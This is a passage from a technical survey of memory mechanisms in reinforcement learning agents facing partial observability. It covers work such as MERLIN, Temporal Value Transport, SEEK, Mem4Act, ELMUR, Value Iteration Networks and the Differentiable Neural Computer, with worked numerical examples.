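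With a camera or distance sensor, two readings are almost never exactly equal, so nearly every match has length zero. Zhumatiy, Gomez and colleagues (2006), in *Metric State Space Reinforcement Learning for a Vision-Capable Mobile Robot*, therefore replaced the count with a sum of squared differences between observations, in which older steps count for less:

distance = Σ λ^τ ‖oₜ₋τ − o′ₜ₋τ‖²

The sum runs over τ, the number of steps back, and λ lies between 0 and 1. A single odd reading now increases the distance without ending the comparison. Zhumatiy and colleagues used this on a real robot that had to find a blue teapot in a walled arena, even when it was out of view. The robot learned to look for the teapot and drive to it within 1,500 to 3,000 actions. Its detailed reward for facing and approaching the teapot also helped, so the speed is not due to the memory alone.

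Kota, Chandra and colleagues (2018), in *Explicit Sequence Proximity Models for Hidden State Identification*, compared exact matching with two looser rules. One skips mismatched steps, and the other also accepts a match a few steps out of place. They conclude that looser rules generally do better, most clearly in a simulated robot task. But only one of the 18 significance tests they report for that task has a p-value below 0.05, so the evidence is weak.

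Nearest Sequence Memory is not differentiable, because the match length is a whole number and a sequence either gets a vote or does not. It also has no encoder to train. The agent learns the stored values, but the rule for comparing histories is fixed, so it cannot learn to match on the light and ignore the colour of the corridor carpet.

### Storing what a recurrent network remembers

A learned key can summarise the history, as in the agent built by Le and colleagues. MERLIN, a DeepMind agent, trains its summary partly by prediction. In the junction example, the key would need to include the colour of the light throughout the corridor, whatever the agent saw there.

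In *Been There, Done That*, Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018) instead put the history in the contents of each entry. Their agent faces a long series of related tasks, such as finding the best of ten slot machines. Its network is an LSTM, a common recurrent design that keeps its memory in a vector called the cell state. The network receives the latest action and reward as inputs, so it can learn a general way of exploring. By the end of a task, the cell state holds what the agent has found out. Earlier agents of this kind then erased the cell state, so they had to explore again if the same task came back.

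Ritter and colleagues save the final cell state in a differentiable neural dictionary, the kind of store that Neural Episodic Control uses for value estimates. The key is an embedding of a cue that identifies the task, such as a barcode. When a similar cue appears, the agent retrieves the nearest saved state, c_ep, and adds it to its current one:

cₜ = iₜ ∘ c_in + fₜ ∘ cₜ₋₁ + rₜ ∘ c_ep

The symbol ∘ means element-by-element multiplication. The three gates iₜ, fₜ and rₜ contain numbers between 0 and 1, which determine how much the network takes from its new input c_in, its previous state and the retrieved state. The network computes the gates itself, so training can adjust how it uses the memory. Ritter and colleagues also tried supplying the retrieved state as an ordinary input, but performance fell to chance. Adding it directly works better because the network already uses the numbers in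 a cell state consistently.

In the slot-machine task, one machine paid out 90% of the time and the others 10%. The agent had ten pulls per visit, and each barcode came up ten times. The agent earned far more than the same network without a store, and more than a network that received the barcode as an extra input. It also improved with repeated visits when the cue was a handwritten character drawn differently each time. In a 16-square grid with a hidden goal, it took one of the shortest routes on its second visit in all the examples that Ritter and colleagues show. They froze the network's weights for these tests, so the improvement came from the stored states.

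Another experiment tested whether the agent considered the likely results of its actions when it used a memory. Each of two first moves usually led to one particular state but sometimes to the other. A cue could then indicate that a state would give the same reward as in an earlier run. If the agent had reached a reward through an unusual transition, it should switch to the other move, which is more likely to lead there. Ritter and colleagues fitted several decision rules to the agent's choices and found that it partly followed the rule that accounts for this. The network had therefore learned to combine a recalled outcome with knowledge of the likely transitions, without a separate planning procedure.

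How the agent decides when to use a memory is less clear. The gate for retrieved states was only slightly more open on average when the agent chose correctly (0.365) than when it chose wrongly (0.358). Ritter and colleagues acknowledge that such a small difference suggests other processes are involved.

The design also leaves part of the aliasing problem unsolved, because the agent must see the identifying cue when it searches the store. If the light is already out of sight at the junction, a key based on the current view cannot find the right cell state. Ritter and colleagues suggest searching with the current cell state instead, for example when an agent can recognise a maze only after seeing several corridors, but they leave this to future work. They did not train the keys through the lookup. They retrieved only one neighbour, whose normalised weight is always 1, so a small change to the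 key would not affect the output.

### Choosing which observations to keep

An agent can also learn to store its observation of the light and not those of the corridor. In *The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), the agent chooses at each step both what to do in the environment and what to do with a small memory. It sees the memory's contents along with its next observation, so an ordinary learning algorithm can train both choices.

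Earlier versions of this idea gave the agent a few bits that it could set freely. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a simple task to show why this is hard to learn. In the task, a hidden force pulls the agent down until it presses a button. One bit is enough to record whether the force is on, but the agent may set the bit to "off" before it has pressed the button and then act as if it could go straight to its reward, and these false records make learning unstable.

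Toro Icarte and colleagues instead propose a buffer of k observations. At each step, the agent can add its current observation, which pushes out the oldest, or leave the buffer as it is. The agent can forget or omit observations, but it cannot record one it never had. A second version also stores the action taken, for tasks where that matters. They report that agents with these buffers usually needed less experience than agents with LSTMs and solved some problems that LSTM agents could not.

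In the junction example, an agent with one slot could save the light and skip everything in the corridor. Its buffer and current view would be "red, junction" however long the corridor was, which avoids the distant-cue problem in Nearest Sequence Memory. Learning to save the light is difficult because the benefit comes only much later.

Demir (2021), in *Learning What to Memorize*, tries to make this easier with an extra reward for keeping rare observations. For a memory m with capacity c, the extra reward is

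β[Σ(1 − P(o)) − c]

where the sum covers the observations in memory, P(o) is how often the agent has seen observation o, and β sets the strength. If the capacity is 2, a memory with two observations that each occur half the time receives −β. Replacing one of them with an observation that occurs 5% of the time raises this to −0.55β. The extra reward is never positive, so that it does not tempt the agent away from its goal. Rarity is only a rough guide to usefulness, though. A crack in the wall may be rarer than the red light and have nothing to do with the junction.

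These buffers start empty in each run and do not store past outcomes. Demir uses the buffer and current observation together as a key to look up Q-values in a table, and the agent has partly chosen that key.

### When a linear memory is enough

Many recent agents track their situation with linear recurrent networks, which are faster to train than LSTMs. They update their hidden state z by multiplying it by a matrix A and adding an encoding φ of the new input b:

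zₖ = A zₖ₋₁ + φ(bₖ)

*Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) shows when linear recurrent memory is enough under partial observability, even though the exact update of a belief state is not linear.

Suppose an agent on a ring of three positions has a belief of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a move always takes it one place clockwise. After a move, the belief is 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, so the probabilities and their logarithms have only changed places. A new observation multiplies each probability by a likelihood, which means adding the likelihood's logarithm to the probability's. Both operations are linear in the logarithms, so a linear memory can track them exactly and recover the belief by exponentiating and rescaling. If the move can fail, each new probability is a weighted sum of old ones, and a linear memory cannot compute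 the logarithm of that sum from the old logarithms.

Zhao and colleagues prove the exact result for hidden states that follow a fixed deterministic sequence. It also holds when the agent's actions affect the state, provided that each action rearranges the states without merging any. The matrix must then depend on the action. The memory needs only one number per state.

They then allow a small probability, proportional to ε, of an unexpected transition. Their linear filter shrinks the old values slightly at each step and gives the latest observation a weight of δ. A small δ averages out noisy observations but slows recovery from an unexpected transition. With a suitable δ, the filter's long-run error probability is at most proportional to ε log(1/ε) when ε is small, the same rate as for the best possible filter. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers ε log(1/ε) by a factor of about 6.7. The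 proof assumes that the observations can eventually distinguish the states.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the filter in a game with 12 positions on a ring and noisy signals from four beacons. Moves overshot 5% of the time and fell short another 5%. The exact belief gave the best results, and the linear filter also learned quickly and scored well. Both were built using the game's rules. A standard linear network that learned from scratch did worse than both, even with 256 numbers in its memory. The proof shows that a good linear memory exists, but training may not find it.

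In very random environments, history may not help any kind of network. If a hidden state switches with probability one half at every step, earlier observations give no information about the current state. In the junction example, by contrast, the light's colour is fixed for the whole run, so a linear memory can in principle retain it until the junction and supply it as part of a key.

### SEEK: similar views, recent steps and a counter

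In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested these problems in robots. Their benchmark, HIDE, has 15 simulated tasks in which similar scenes call for different actions depending on what has happened. Five involve counting, such as pressing a button three times. Five involve recalling something no longer visible, such as which drawer was open at the start. The other five involve tracking progress, such as while searching a set of drawers.

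Their system, SEEK, uses three kinds of memory, all of which it resets after each run:

- The recent window holds the last six interactions in order.
- The anchor is one older interaction from the same run. SEEK compares the current image with all those that have left the window and retrieves the most similar, measured by the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors.
- The progress counter starts at zero and goes up by one whenever the network predicts that a stage of the task has ended.

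The network then uses attention, a learned weighting of its inputs, to combine these memories with the current view before choosing where to move. SEEK succeeded in 62.9% of test runs, compared with 51.2% for SAM2Act+, the best of the other systems.

| Type of task | SEEK | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| Counting repetitions | 61.6% | 46.4% |
| Recalling earlier scenes | 59.2% | 49.6% |
| Tracking progress | 68.0% | 60.8% |

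Each task had only 25 test runs, so one run changes a task's score by four percentage points. SEEK had or tied for the highest score on nine of the 15 tasks. It did worst relative to the other systems at weighing a pepper and moving it to another container, where it succeeded in 24% of runs and another memory-based system succeeded in all of them.

The two additional memories help when visual similarity is not enough. The scene looks the same after the second and third press of a button, so finding a similar image does not show how many times the robot has pressed it. When Shi and colleagues added the memories one at a time, the counter helped most with counting, raising success by 14.0 percentage points. The window then added 12.0 points on progress tracking, and the anchor added 11.6 points on recalling earlier scenes. But the window has to be long enough. Success at counting was 46.4%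 with no entries, 44.2% with two, and 61.6% with six.

The counter depends on the network's own predictions, so if the network misses the end of a stage, the counter may stay one step behind. The anchor's key describes only the current image, so it works well for finding an earlier view of the same scene, such as a cabinet before the robot closed its drawer. But in the maze, a view of the junction would be more likely to retrieve another junction than the red light, because the light looks nothing like the junction where the agent needs to remember it.

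On a real robot, SEEK succeeded in 89% of runs across four tasks, compared with 47% for SAM2Act+, again with 25 runs per task. It learned all of these skills by copying demonstrations. Its memories help the robot work out what has already happened, but they contain no value estimates or other record of how well an action turned out.

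## MERLIN: storing a predictive summary of what was seen

In the maze with two identical junctions, an agent with one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' buffers has to learn from a much later reward that the light was worth keeping. MERLIN, the agent Wayne, Hung and colleagues present in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (2018), instead learns what to store mainly by predicting and reconstructing its observations, and finds uses for the stored material later. They argue that a large memory is not enough to cope with partial observability, because it must also hold the right information in a usable form.

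### Delays longer than the training window

Researchers often train an agent with a memory "end to end", meaning that they adjust the encoder, the memory and the policy together to make rewarded actions more likely. The usual rule is

Δθ ∝ Σₜ Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here θ is the set of adjustable parameters, Rₜ is the return from step t onwards, and π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability the agent gave the action it took, given its recurrent state hₜ. The gradient ∇ gives the change in each parameter that would make the action more likely, and a higher return makes that change larger.

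To compute how the encoder affected a later action, the training procedure has to work backwards through every step in between, using a record of the network's state at each one. This takes a lot of memory and computation over long runs, so engineers divide a run into windows and trace corrections only within each window. In MERLIN's three-dimensional tasks, the window was 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds of play.

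Suppose the agent passes a red light, walks for 30 seconds (450 steps at 15 steps per second) and correctly turns left at a junction. The training signal from that turn reaches back only 20 steps. It can improve how the agent searches its memory at the junction, but not how the encoder stored the light. The encoder therefore learns to keep only what helps within the next 1.3 seconds, and if it drops the colour, the agent can't recover it from memory later.

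A longer window helps only to some extent. Wayne and colleagues calculate that, at 15 steps per second, an agent would need a record of about 1.3 million network states to remember something from 24 hours ago. They also tried windows ten times as long for an agent whose memory was trained end to end. The agent improved on a few tasks, but it needed much more training and never matched MERLIN. On a task with three mazes to remember, the longer window made no difference.

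### The memory-based predictor

MERLIN has a policy and a separate memory-based predictor that summarises observations and stores the summaries. In the three-dimensional tasks, each observation includes a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, the agent's velocity, its last action and reward, and sometimes a written instruction. The image alone contains 12,288 numbers. The predictor compresses all of this into a state variable z of 200 numbers, in three steps:

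1. Before the observation arrives, the predictor uses its recurrent state and what it has just read from memory to predict z. This prediction, the prior p, is a probability distribution with a mean and a spread for each number.
2. When the observation arrives, another network uses it to correct the prior. The corrected distribution is the posterior q.
3. The predictor draws z from the posterior, passes it to the policy and stores it.

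Training minimises the sum of three terms, with weights that Wayne and colleagues set by hand:

loss = reconstruction error + return error + KL(q ‖ p)

A set of decoder networks reconstructs the image and the other inputs from z, and the reconstruction error measures how far the results are from the originals. If z leaves out the colour of the light, the reconstructed light has the wrong colour and the error rises, whether or not the colour has ever affected a reward. The training signal arrives at the same step as the observation, so the length of the corridor doesn't affect it.

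The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the posterior is from the prior. For a single number, if both distributions have the same standard deviation σ, it equals (μ_q − μ_p)² / 2σ², where μ_q and μ_p are the posterior and prior means. With σ = 1, a prior mean of 0 and a posterior mean of 2 give a penalty of 2. With a prior mean of 1.5, the penalty is only 0.125. The predictor can therefore reduce its loss by predicting observations better. Memory helps because an agent that has already visited a room can predict what it will see through the doorway.

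Reconstruction can neglect a small object that matters a great deal, because the object may cover only a few pixels. The return error addresses this by requiring z to predict the coming rewards as well. Agents performed well over a range of weights on this term, but a very low weight made z insensitive to reward, and a very high weight made z lose information from the other inputs. The weights that produced the clearest images did not produce the best performance. Reward thus still influences what MERLIN stores through a prediction made at every step, not only through the success of a much later action.

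### Reading, writing and adding what came next

MERLIN writes the new z to a fresh row of memory at every step, without choosing which moments to keep. In the three-dimensional tasks, the memory has 1,350 rows, enough for 90 seconds. In longer runs, the agent overwrites the row it has read least.

To search the memory, the predictor's recurrent network produces a key, and the agent computes the cosine similarity cⱼ between the key and each row j. The weight of each row is

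wⱼ = exp(βcⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(βcᵢ)

and the result of the search is the weighted average of the rows. The network also sets β, which controls how sharply the search favours the best match. For three rows with similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, β = 1 gives weights of 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, while β = 10 gives the first row a weight of 0.98. Unlike Neural Episodic Control, which uses only the 50 nearest entries, MERLIN gives every row some weight. The memory is a simplified version of the one in the Differentiable Neural Computer, an earlier network that learns to read from and write to an external store.

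A summary of one moment cannot include what happened next. When the agent first approaches an object, for example, it does not yet know whether eating the object will bring a reward. MERLIN therefore gives each row a second half, which it fills in afterwards with a weighted sum of the summaries that followed:

(1 − γ) Σ γ^(t′−t) z_t′, summed over all later steps t′

With γ = 0.96, the weight halves about every 17 steps, or 1.1 seconds. Wayne and colleagues call this retroactive memory updating. A row therefore resembles an entry in episodic control. Both record a situation and its outcome, but the row describes the outcome instead of reducing it to a single value.

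They tested it in a room with eight kinds of objects, whose values changed from run to run, so the agent had to try each kind and remember which ones were good. A simple classifier could tell whether an object was good 63% of the time from the z that MERLIN stored just before it first ate the object, and 93% of the time from the second half of the same row. The first figure was above 50% because trained agents mostly ate good objects. Removing the retroactive update slowed learning but lowered final performance only modestly, and did less harm than removing any other part they tested.

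### Blocking the gradient from the policy

MERLIN's policy receives z and can search the memory with its own key, but it cannot write to the memory. Wayne and colleagues also block the gradient between the policy and the predictor, so policy updates treat z and the memory as fixed inputs. If a left turn brings a reward, the update makes the policy more likely to turn left in that situation but does not change the encoder that produced the stored summaries.

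The block was meant to test whether an agent needs gradients from its decisions to learn what to store. MERLIN learned its tasks without them, so evidently it does not. Removing the block made no obvious difference on a maze task. The separation is incomplete, however, because reward reaches the predictor through the return error, and the policy's choices determine which observations the predictor learns from.

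### Card matching and mazes

Wayne and colleagues compared MERLIN mainly with two agents trained end to end. RL-LSTM has a recurrent network but no external memory, while RL-MEM adds a memory with as many rows as MERLIN's.

The simplest task was the children's game in which players turn over cards to find matching pairs. The agent had eight pairs on a four-by-four grid and 24 moves, the most that an optimal player would need. The pictures shifted, rotated and changed size slightly each time they appeared. MERLIN found an optimal strategy. In one game that Wayne and colleagues illustrate, it read the memory row for a matching card one step before choosing that card. RL-LSTM and RL-MEM did not solve the game, although the training window covered all 24 moves. Learning from reward therefore has another problem besides short windows. Even when a correction can reach the moment of storage, the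 agent has to find a useful way to encode the cards by chance before it has any success to learn from.

In the navigation tasks, the agent had 90 seconds in a new, randomly generated maze to reach a goal as often as possible. After each visit, the game moved the agent to a random starting point. The table gives the average number of visits, along with the results of professional game testers who had 15 minutes to practise each version.

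| Maze | MERLIN | RL-LSTM | RL-MEM | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40 | 24 | 24 | 31 |
| No skyline to navigate by | 29 | 24 | 24 | 29 |
| Large | 24 | 11 | 11 | 19 |
| Doors that open and close | 32 | 19 | 19 | 24 |

MERLIN reached the goal more than twice as often as the other agents in the large mazes, and only MERLIN found the goal faster on later visits. RL-LSTM and RL-MEM had identical scores, so adding 1,350 rows of memory did not help an agent that had to learn from reward what to store in them. This result is the most direct support for the thesis. Reconstruction also gives MERLIN's visual system extra training, which might have helped. But MERLIN's performance fell when Wayne and colleagues removed the memory and kept the predictions, so better vision cannot explain the whole advantage. It also fell when they kept the memory and trained the predictor only to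 predict returns.

A test of latent learning is closest to the problem of the light. The agent first collected apples in a T-shaped maze with an object in each arm, when neither object had any value. It then collected apples in a corridor for longer than the training window. Back in the maze, it saw a copy of one of the objects in a glass case and had to choose the closed door with that object behind it. MERLIN learned to do this, while the agents trained end to end chose at random. When MERLIN saw the case, its policy read most strongly from a memory of approaching the same object earlier.

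### What the memory contained

Wayne and colleagues also examined whether MERLIN's internal state contained the goal's position. They trained a separate small decoder network to predict which square of a 15 by 15 grid the goal was in. Its inputs were the current z, the predictor's recurrent state h and the material m just read from memory. Training the decoder did not change the agent.

The average error was 1.67 units, adding horizontal and vertical distance. If goals were spread evenly over the grid, always guessing the middle square would give an error of about 7.5. Accuracy improved as the agent revisited the goal, which suggests that it combined information from several journeys. The same method worked less well on the internal states of RL-LSTM and RL-MEM, or on the output of an image encoder alone.

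Because the decoder received z, h and m together, the result does not show how much of the information came from the stored rows. In the T-shaped maze, however, a classifier that used only the memory reads identified the correct arm almost perfectly. This kind of decoding could help an auditor find out what information an agent has, but the recovered information may not affect what the agent does.

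The predictor made three memory searches at every step, and each came to specialise in a different part of the route. One read memories from places just ahead of the agent, and another from around the goal. The third switched between places on the way, particularly doorways near the goal's room. Nobody had programmed this division, and it appeared reliably across five trained agents.

Wayne and colleagues interpret the memory reads near the doorways as evidence of hierarchical goal-directed behaviour. The reads provide information that could be used to construct a route, but MERLIN does not search through future moves, so this is not planning. The researchers' tests removed the whole memory rather than individual reads, so it is unclear how much the agent depended on those near the doorways.

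### Temporal Value Transport

An agent that stores everything it sees must still learn to seek out useful information. In the latent learning task, MERLIN passed the objects while collecting apples. If seeing them had required a detour, it would have had to learn that the detour was worthwhile from a reward that came much later. With a discount factor of 0.96, a reward 450 steps away counts for about one hundred-millionth of its value. Without discounting, the agent credits the detour with all later rewards, including many that had nothing to do with it.

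Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, use memory reads to pick out the actions that deserve credit. If the agent strongly recalls an earlier moment when it is about to earn a reward, that moment probably mattered. Their method, Temporal Value Transport, waits until a run is over and looks for reads whose strength exceeded a threshold. For each one, at time t′, it adds part of the agent's value estimate V to the reward recorded at earlier steps t:

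rₜ ← rₜ + α · w(t) · V(t′ + 1)

Here w(t) is the read's weight on the memory from step t, and α reduces the amount transferred. If V is 10, α is 0.9 and w(t) is 0.5 for the step when the agent saw the light, the method adds 4.5 to the reward for that step. Ordinary reinforcement learning then makes the actions that led to the light more likely. The method skips very recent steps, which normal discounting already handles.

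The underlying agent is a simplified version of MERLIN that also reconstructs its observations. When it only had to remember a coloured square through 30 seconds of apple collecting, it learned to choose the matching square. The same agent without reconstruction did worse, which agrees with MERLIN's results.

In a harder version, the agent first had to search two rooms for the square. The apples were worth five points each, and their total varied from run to run with a standard deviation of about 25 points. Only the agent with Temporal Value Transport learned to search for the square. The others found it by accident or not at all. In another task, the agent had to pick up a key to open a door after the apples. The correct action at the door was the same with or without the key, so the policy did not need to remember anything. But to predict its reward, the agent had to recall whether it had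 the key, and this recall was enough for the method to credit picking it up.

Hung and colleagues found that an agent without an external memory could also learn the key task when the apple rewards varied little. Temporal Value Transport therefore helped in that task mainly by improving credit assignment rather than recall. However, an irrelevant read can cause the method to credit an action unrelated to the reward. On a set of ordinary tasks, the agent did slightly worse with the method than without it on one task and about as well on many others. The method also makes value estimates harder to interpret. In the search task, the estimates in the first phase were higher than the discounted rewards that followed because they included the transferred value.

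### Teaching robots what to remember

MERLIN's experiments date from 2018 and took place in simulation. More recent work tests the same thesis on robots that learn by copying demonstrations rather than from reward.

*Remember what you did?* (2026) introduces the Compressed Action Memory Policy, or CAMP. Its memory is a recurrent network that learns to reconstruct a compressed version of the robot's past movements, which describes them as a sum of smooth waves and keeps only the 32 slowest. A codebook then replaces the memory's state with the nearest of 128 learned vectors. The network that chooses the next movements receives only this vector and the current observation, so it gets at most seven bits of information about the past at each step.

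On one real-robot task, the robot had to push a T-shaped block into several goal regions without repeating any. With 100 demonstrations each, CAMP succeeded in seven of ten runs, while the same action network without memory failed in all ten. The results were the same for swapping two cans and for wiping two identical plates with different brushes, where the current image does not show which plate the robot has already wiped. Ten runs are too few for a precise success rate, but the difference is clear.

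The jump from 0% to 70% shows that the robot needs memory, but not that reconstruction is a good way to train it. A simulated version of the block task gives evidence for reconstruction: CAMP succeeded in 94% of runs, compared with 66% when the memory and action network learned together from the start. Removing the codebook, which compresses the memory, lowered success to 60%, apparently because the action network overfit to details of particular demonstrations.

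The 94% success rate also depended on adapting the memory after it had learned to reconstruct. Success was 80% when the memory stayed frozen, and 46% when corrections from the action network could change it immediately. It rose to 94% when those corrections began only after the action network had learned to use the frozen memory, even though they made the memory's reconstructions less accurate, raising the error from 0.35 to 1.46.

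Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with *Mem4Act*, which compresses the robot's history into a much larger memory of 512 vectors. The system trains these vectors by answering questions about the past, such as the colour of a block that is now covered, and by reconstructing visual features of important earlier images. Unlike MERLIN's training, this relies on annotations of the task's stages, so people partly decide in advance what the robot should remember.

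On 16 simulated tasks, the order of training mattered more than the extra objectives:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Actions only | 31.5% |
| Actions, questions and visual features together from the start | 33.4% |
| Memory first, then frozen while the policy learns | 18.4% |
| Memory first, then adjusted at the policy's full learning rate | 43.3% |
| Memory first, then adjusted at a tenth of that rate | 49.9% |

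MERLIN learned well with the gradient from its policy blocked, but CAMP and Mem4Act both did much better when the action network could adjust the memory. One likely reason is that MERLIN's predictor kept learning from the agent's experience, including its rewards, throughout training, while a frozen memory cannot adapt.

Mem4Act also tests the effect of memory size. Success rose from 40.1% with 128 vectors to 49.9% with 512, then fell to 42.8% with 1,024. The best arrangement makes groups of vectors cover different periods of the history before combining them. Without any such structure, 512 vectors gave 33.3%, less than 128 vectors with it. Organisation made a larger difference than size in these tests.

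Zhang and colleagues tested whether the policy used its memory by replacing the robot's history with one from another run of the same task, while leaving the current observation unchanged. The success rate fell from 49.9% to 16.1%. This is stronger evidence than decoding because it shows that the memory's contents affect what the robot does.

Compression still loses information. On tasks that involved keeping track of where things were, Mem4Act succeeded in 31.5% of runs, while MemER, which retrieves selected past images, succeeded in 53.2%. On four real-robot tasks, however, Mem4Act averaged 81.5%, compared with 42.0% for the best of the other systems trained on the same demonstrations and 42.5% for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model with no training on these tasks.

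### Keeping information and replacing it

A useful memory can also be trained without reconstruction. *ELMUR* (Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) adds a small set of memory slots to every layer of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network processes a run in short segments and carries the slots from one segment to the next. It is trained only to copy demonstrated actions.

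ELMUR fills the empty slots first. After that, it updates the slot that has gone longest without a change, blending old and new contents:

new slot = λ · candidate + (1 − λ) · old slot

With λ = 0.5, only an eighth of the original vector remains after three updates. But the network computes the candidate from both the old slot and the latest segment, so it can copy an important fact forward. In a simple maze where the agent sees a cue at the start and needs it at the end, ELMUR succeeded every time with corridors of up to a million steps. It also had the best success rate on 21 of 23 simulated robot tasks that require memory, and the top score on 24 of the 48 tasks in POPGym, a broader benchmark.

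These results show that an agent can learn to remember over very long delays without predicting its observations. They are consistent with MERLIN's argument about reward, because a demonstration gives the correct action at every step, a much more direct signal than a reward at the end. The million-step maze is also easy in one respect, because the agent only has to remember a single cue that never changes.

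In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the cue does change. Their maze is a series of corridors, each with a new instruction to turn left or right at the end. The agent has to replace the old instruction every time, and a run succeeds only if every turn is correct. They compared an LSTM with a transformer called GTrXL and two newer designs, Fast and Forgetful Memory and Stable Hadamard Memory. The table gives success rates for corridors of random length, up to 10 steps.

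| Corridors | LSTM | Fast and Forgetful | Stable Hadamard | GTrXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Three of the four could remember one instruction, but only the LSTM could keep replacing it. Fast and Forgetful Memory did much better when all corridors had the same length, scoring perfectly in most settings, so its main difficulty was unpredictable timing. Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute the LSTM's success to its forget gate, which learns when to discard old information. A simpler recurrent network without gates did much worse, which supports this explanation.

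The comparison points to a possible weakness in MERLIN's design, although it included neither MERLIN nor ELMUR. MERLIN stores a new instruction in a new row and leaves the old one in place. Its similarity search has no built-in preference for recent rows, so the agent would have to learn to tell which instruction was current. MERLIN's own experiments hardly tested this ability. Doors opened and closed in one of the mazes, but the goal stayed in the same place throughout each run, so a memory of its location never went out of date.

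Forgetting does not solve every updating problem either. In a second task, the agent had to find cubes by colour on a grid, but it saw the colours only at certain moments, and some cubes jumped to new positions. With one cube, the LSTM succeeded in only 52% of runs, while the three newer designs succeeded every time. With three cubes, every agent scored zero. The agent can't simply discard an outdated memory, because it has to update the position of the cube that moved and keep the positions of the others.

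## Memory Augmented Control Networks: planning on a partly seen map

MERLIN learned to return quickly to a goal in a new maze without searching through future moves. *Memory Augmented Control Networks* (Khan, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) combines an external memory with a network that runs value iteration, a standard method for finding the best route on a known map. The agent has no such map. It sees only the area around it and needs the memory to keep track of what it has found elsewhere.

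### Value iteration

Value iteration gives each state s a value V(s), the highest expected return available from there. All values start at 0. The algorithm then sweeps over the states repeatedly, replacing each value with

Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) Vₖ(s′)]

The expression in square brackets is the Q-value of action a, based on the values from the previous sweep.

As an example, an agent moves along a corridor of four squares and always knows where it is. Entering square 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Every move succeeds, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

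| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one sweep | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After two sweeps | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The first sweep changes only square 3, the only square where a move earns a reward. In the second sweep, moving east from square 2 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A third sweep would give square 1 a value of 0.81. After that, the values stop changing, and the best move from every square is east. Value spreads by one square per sweep, so reaching squares far from the goal takes many sweeps.

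### The same update as a convolution

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over an image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels around each position. In the corridor, a kernel for "east" can multiply the reward in the square to the right by 1 and the value of that square by 0.9. A kernel for "west" does the same with the square to the left. Applying both produces two images of Q-values, one per action, and taking the larger number at each position completes a sweep. This reproduces the table except at the goal, where the run ends.

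In *Value Iteration Networks*, Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) built a network that repeats this operation K times. Because every step is differentiable, training can trace an error in the chosen action back through all K sweeps to the kernels and to the layers that turn a picture into a map of rewards. In their grid worlds, the network learned to give obstacles a large negative reward, the goal a large positive one and open floor a small negative one. It relied on penalties to avoid walls because its kernels were the same everywhere and so couldn't represent a wall as a move that fails.

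With the whole map visible, the Value Iteration Network reached the goal in 97% of new 28 by 28 mazes after learning to copy shortest paths. Two ordinary convolutional networks reached it in 74.2% and 76.6%. The better of the two chose the wrong action slightly less often than the Value Iteration Network, but its errors did more damage to the route. Reusing the same weights in every sweep helped. With separate weights for each sweep, success on 16 by 16 maps fell from 99.3% to 95.6%. When the network had only a fifth of the training data, it fell from 98.2% to 91.9%.

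### What goes wrong when part of the map is unseen

A Value Iteration Network plans on a single observation. In the problem Khan and colleagues define, an observation marks obstacles with −1 and both free and unseen squares with 0, so an unseen obstacle looks the same as a free square.

Suppose the goal lies directly behind the wall at the end of a long tunnel, and the only open route goes back out and around, taking 40 moves. The agent sees three squares in each direction. It sees the wall when it reaches the end of the tunnel, so it turns back. After three steps, the wall is out of view and the goal seems to be only 5 moves away. That apparent route is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.66, while the open route takes 37 more moves and is worth 0.9³⁶ = 0.02. The agent turns around again, sees the wall, and the cycle repeats. This is aliasing, because the middle of the tunnel looks the same on the way in and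 on the way out but requires opposite moves.

The simplest remedy is to add up the observations. If z is the observation at each step, laid out on the full grid, the map so far is

m = max(Σ z, −1)

where the maximum is taken square by square. An obstacle that the agent has seen three times sums to −3, which the formula raises to −1, and the obstacle stays on the map after it leaves the agent's view. This works only if the agent knows exactly where it is and its sensor makes no mistakes. Khan and colleagues wanted the network to learn for itself which parts of the past to keep, and for that they used an existing memory design.

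### The Differentiable Neural Computer

Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, connected a recurrent network, called the controller, to a memory matrix. Their Differentiable Neural Computer, or DNC, reads by taking a weighted average of the rows. To write, it partly erases each row and adds new content, again in proportion to a weight:

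row ← row × (1 − w·e) + w·v

Here w is the row's weight, e determines which numbers to erase, and v is the new content. The controller learns to produce all of these, and it can set the weights in three ways.

The first is the search by content that MERLIN also uses. The key can be incomplete. When Graves and colleagues loaded a map of the London Underground into the memory, each row held two connected stations and the line joining them. To find the next stop east of Oxford Circus on the Central line, the controller produced a key with the destination left blank, and the matching row contained the answer, Tottenham Court Road.

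The second finds free space. Each row has a usage between 0 and 1, which rises when the controller writes to the row and can fall after a read. *Partially Non-Recurrent Controllers for Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (2018) sets out the rule, which sorts the rows from least to most used and gives the row in position j the weight

aⱼ = (1 − uⱼ) · u₁ · u₂ · … · uⱼ₋₁

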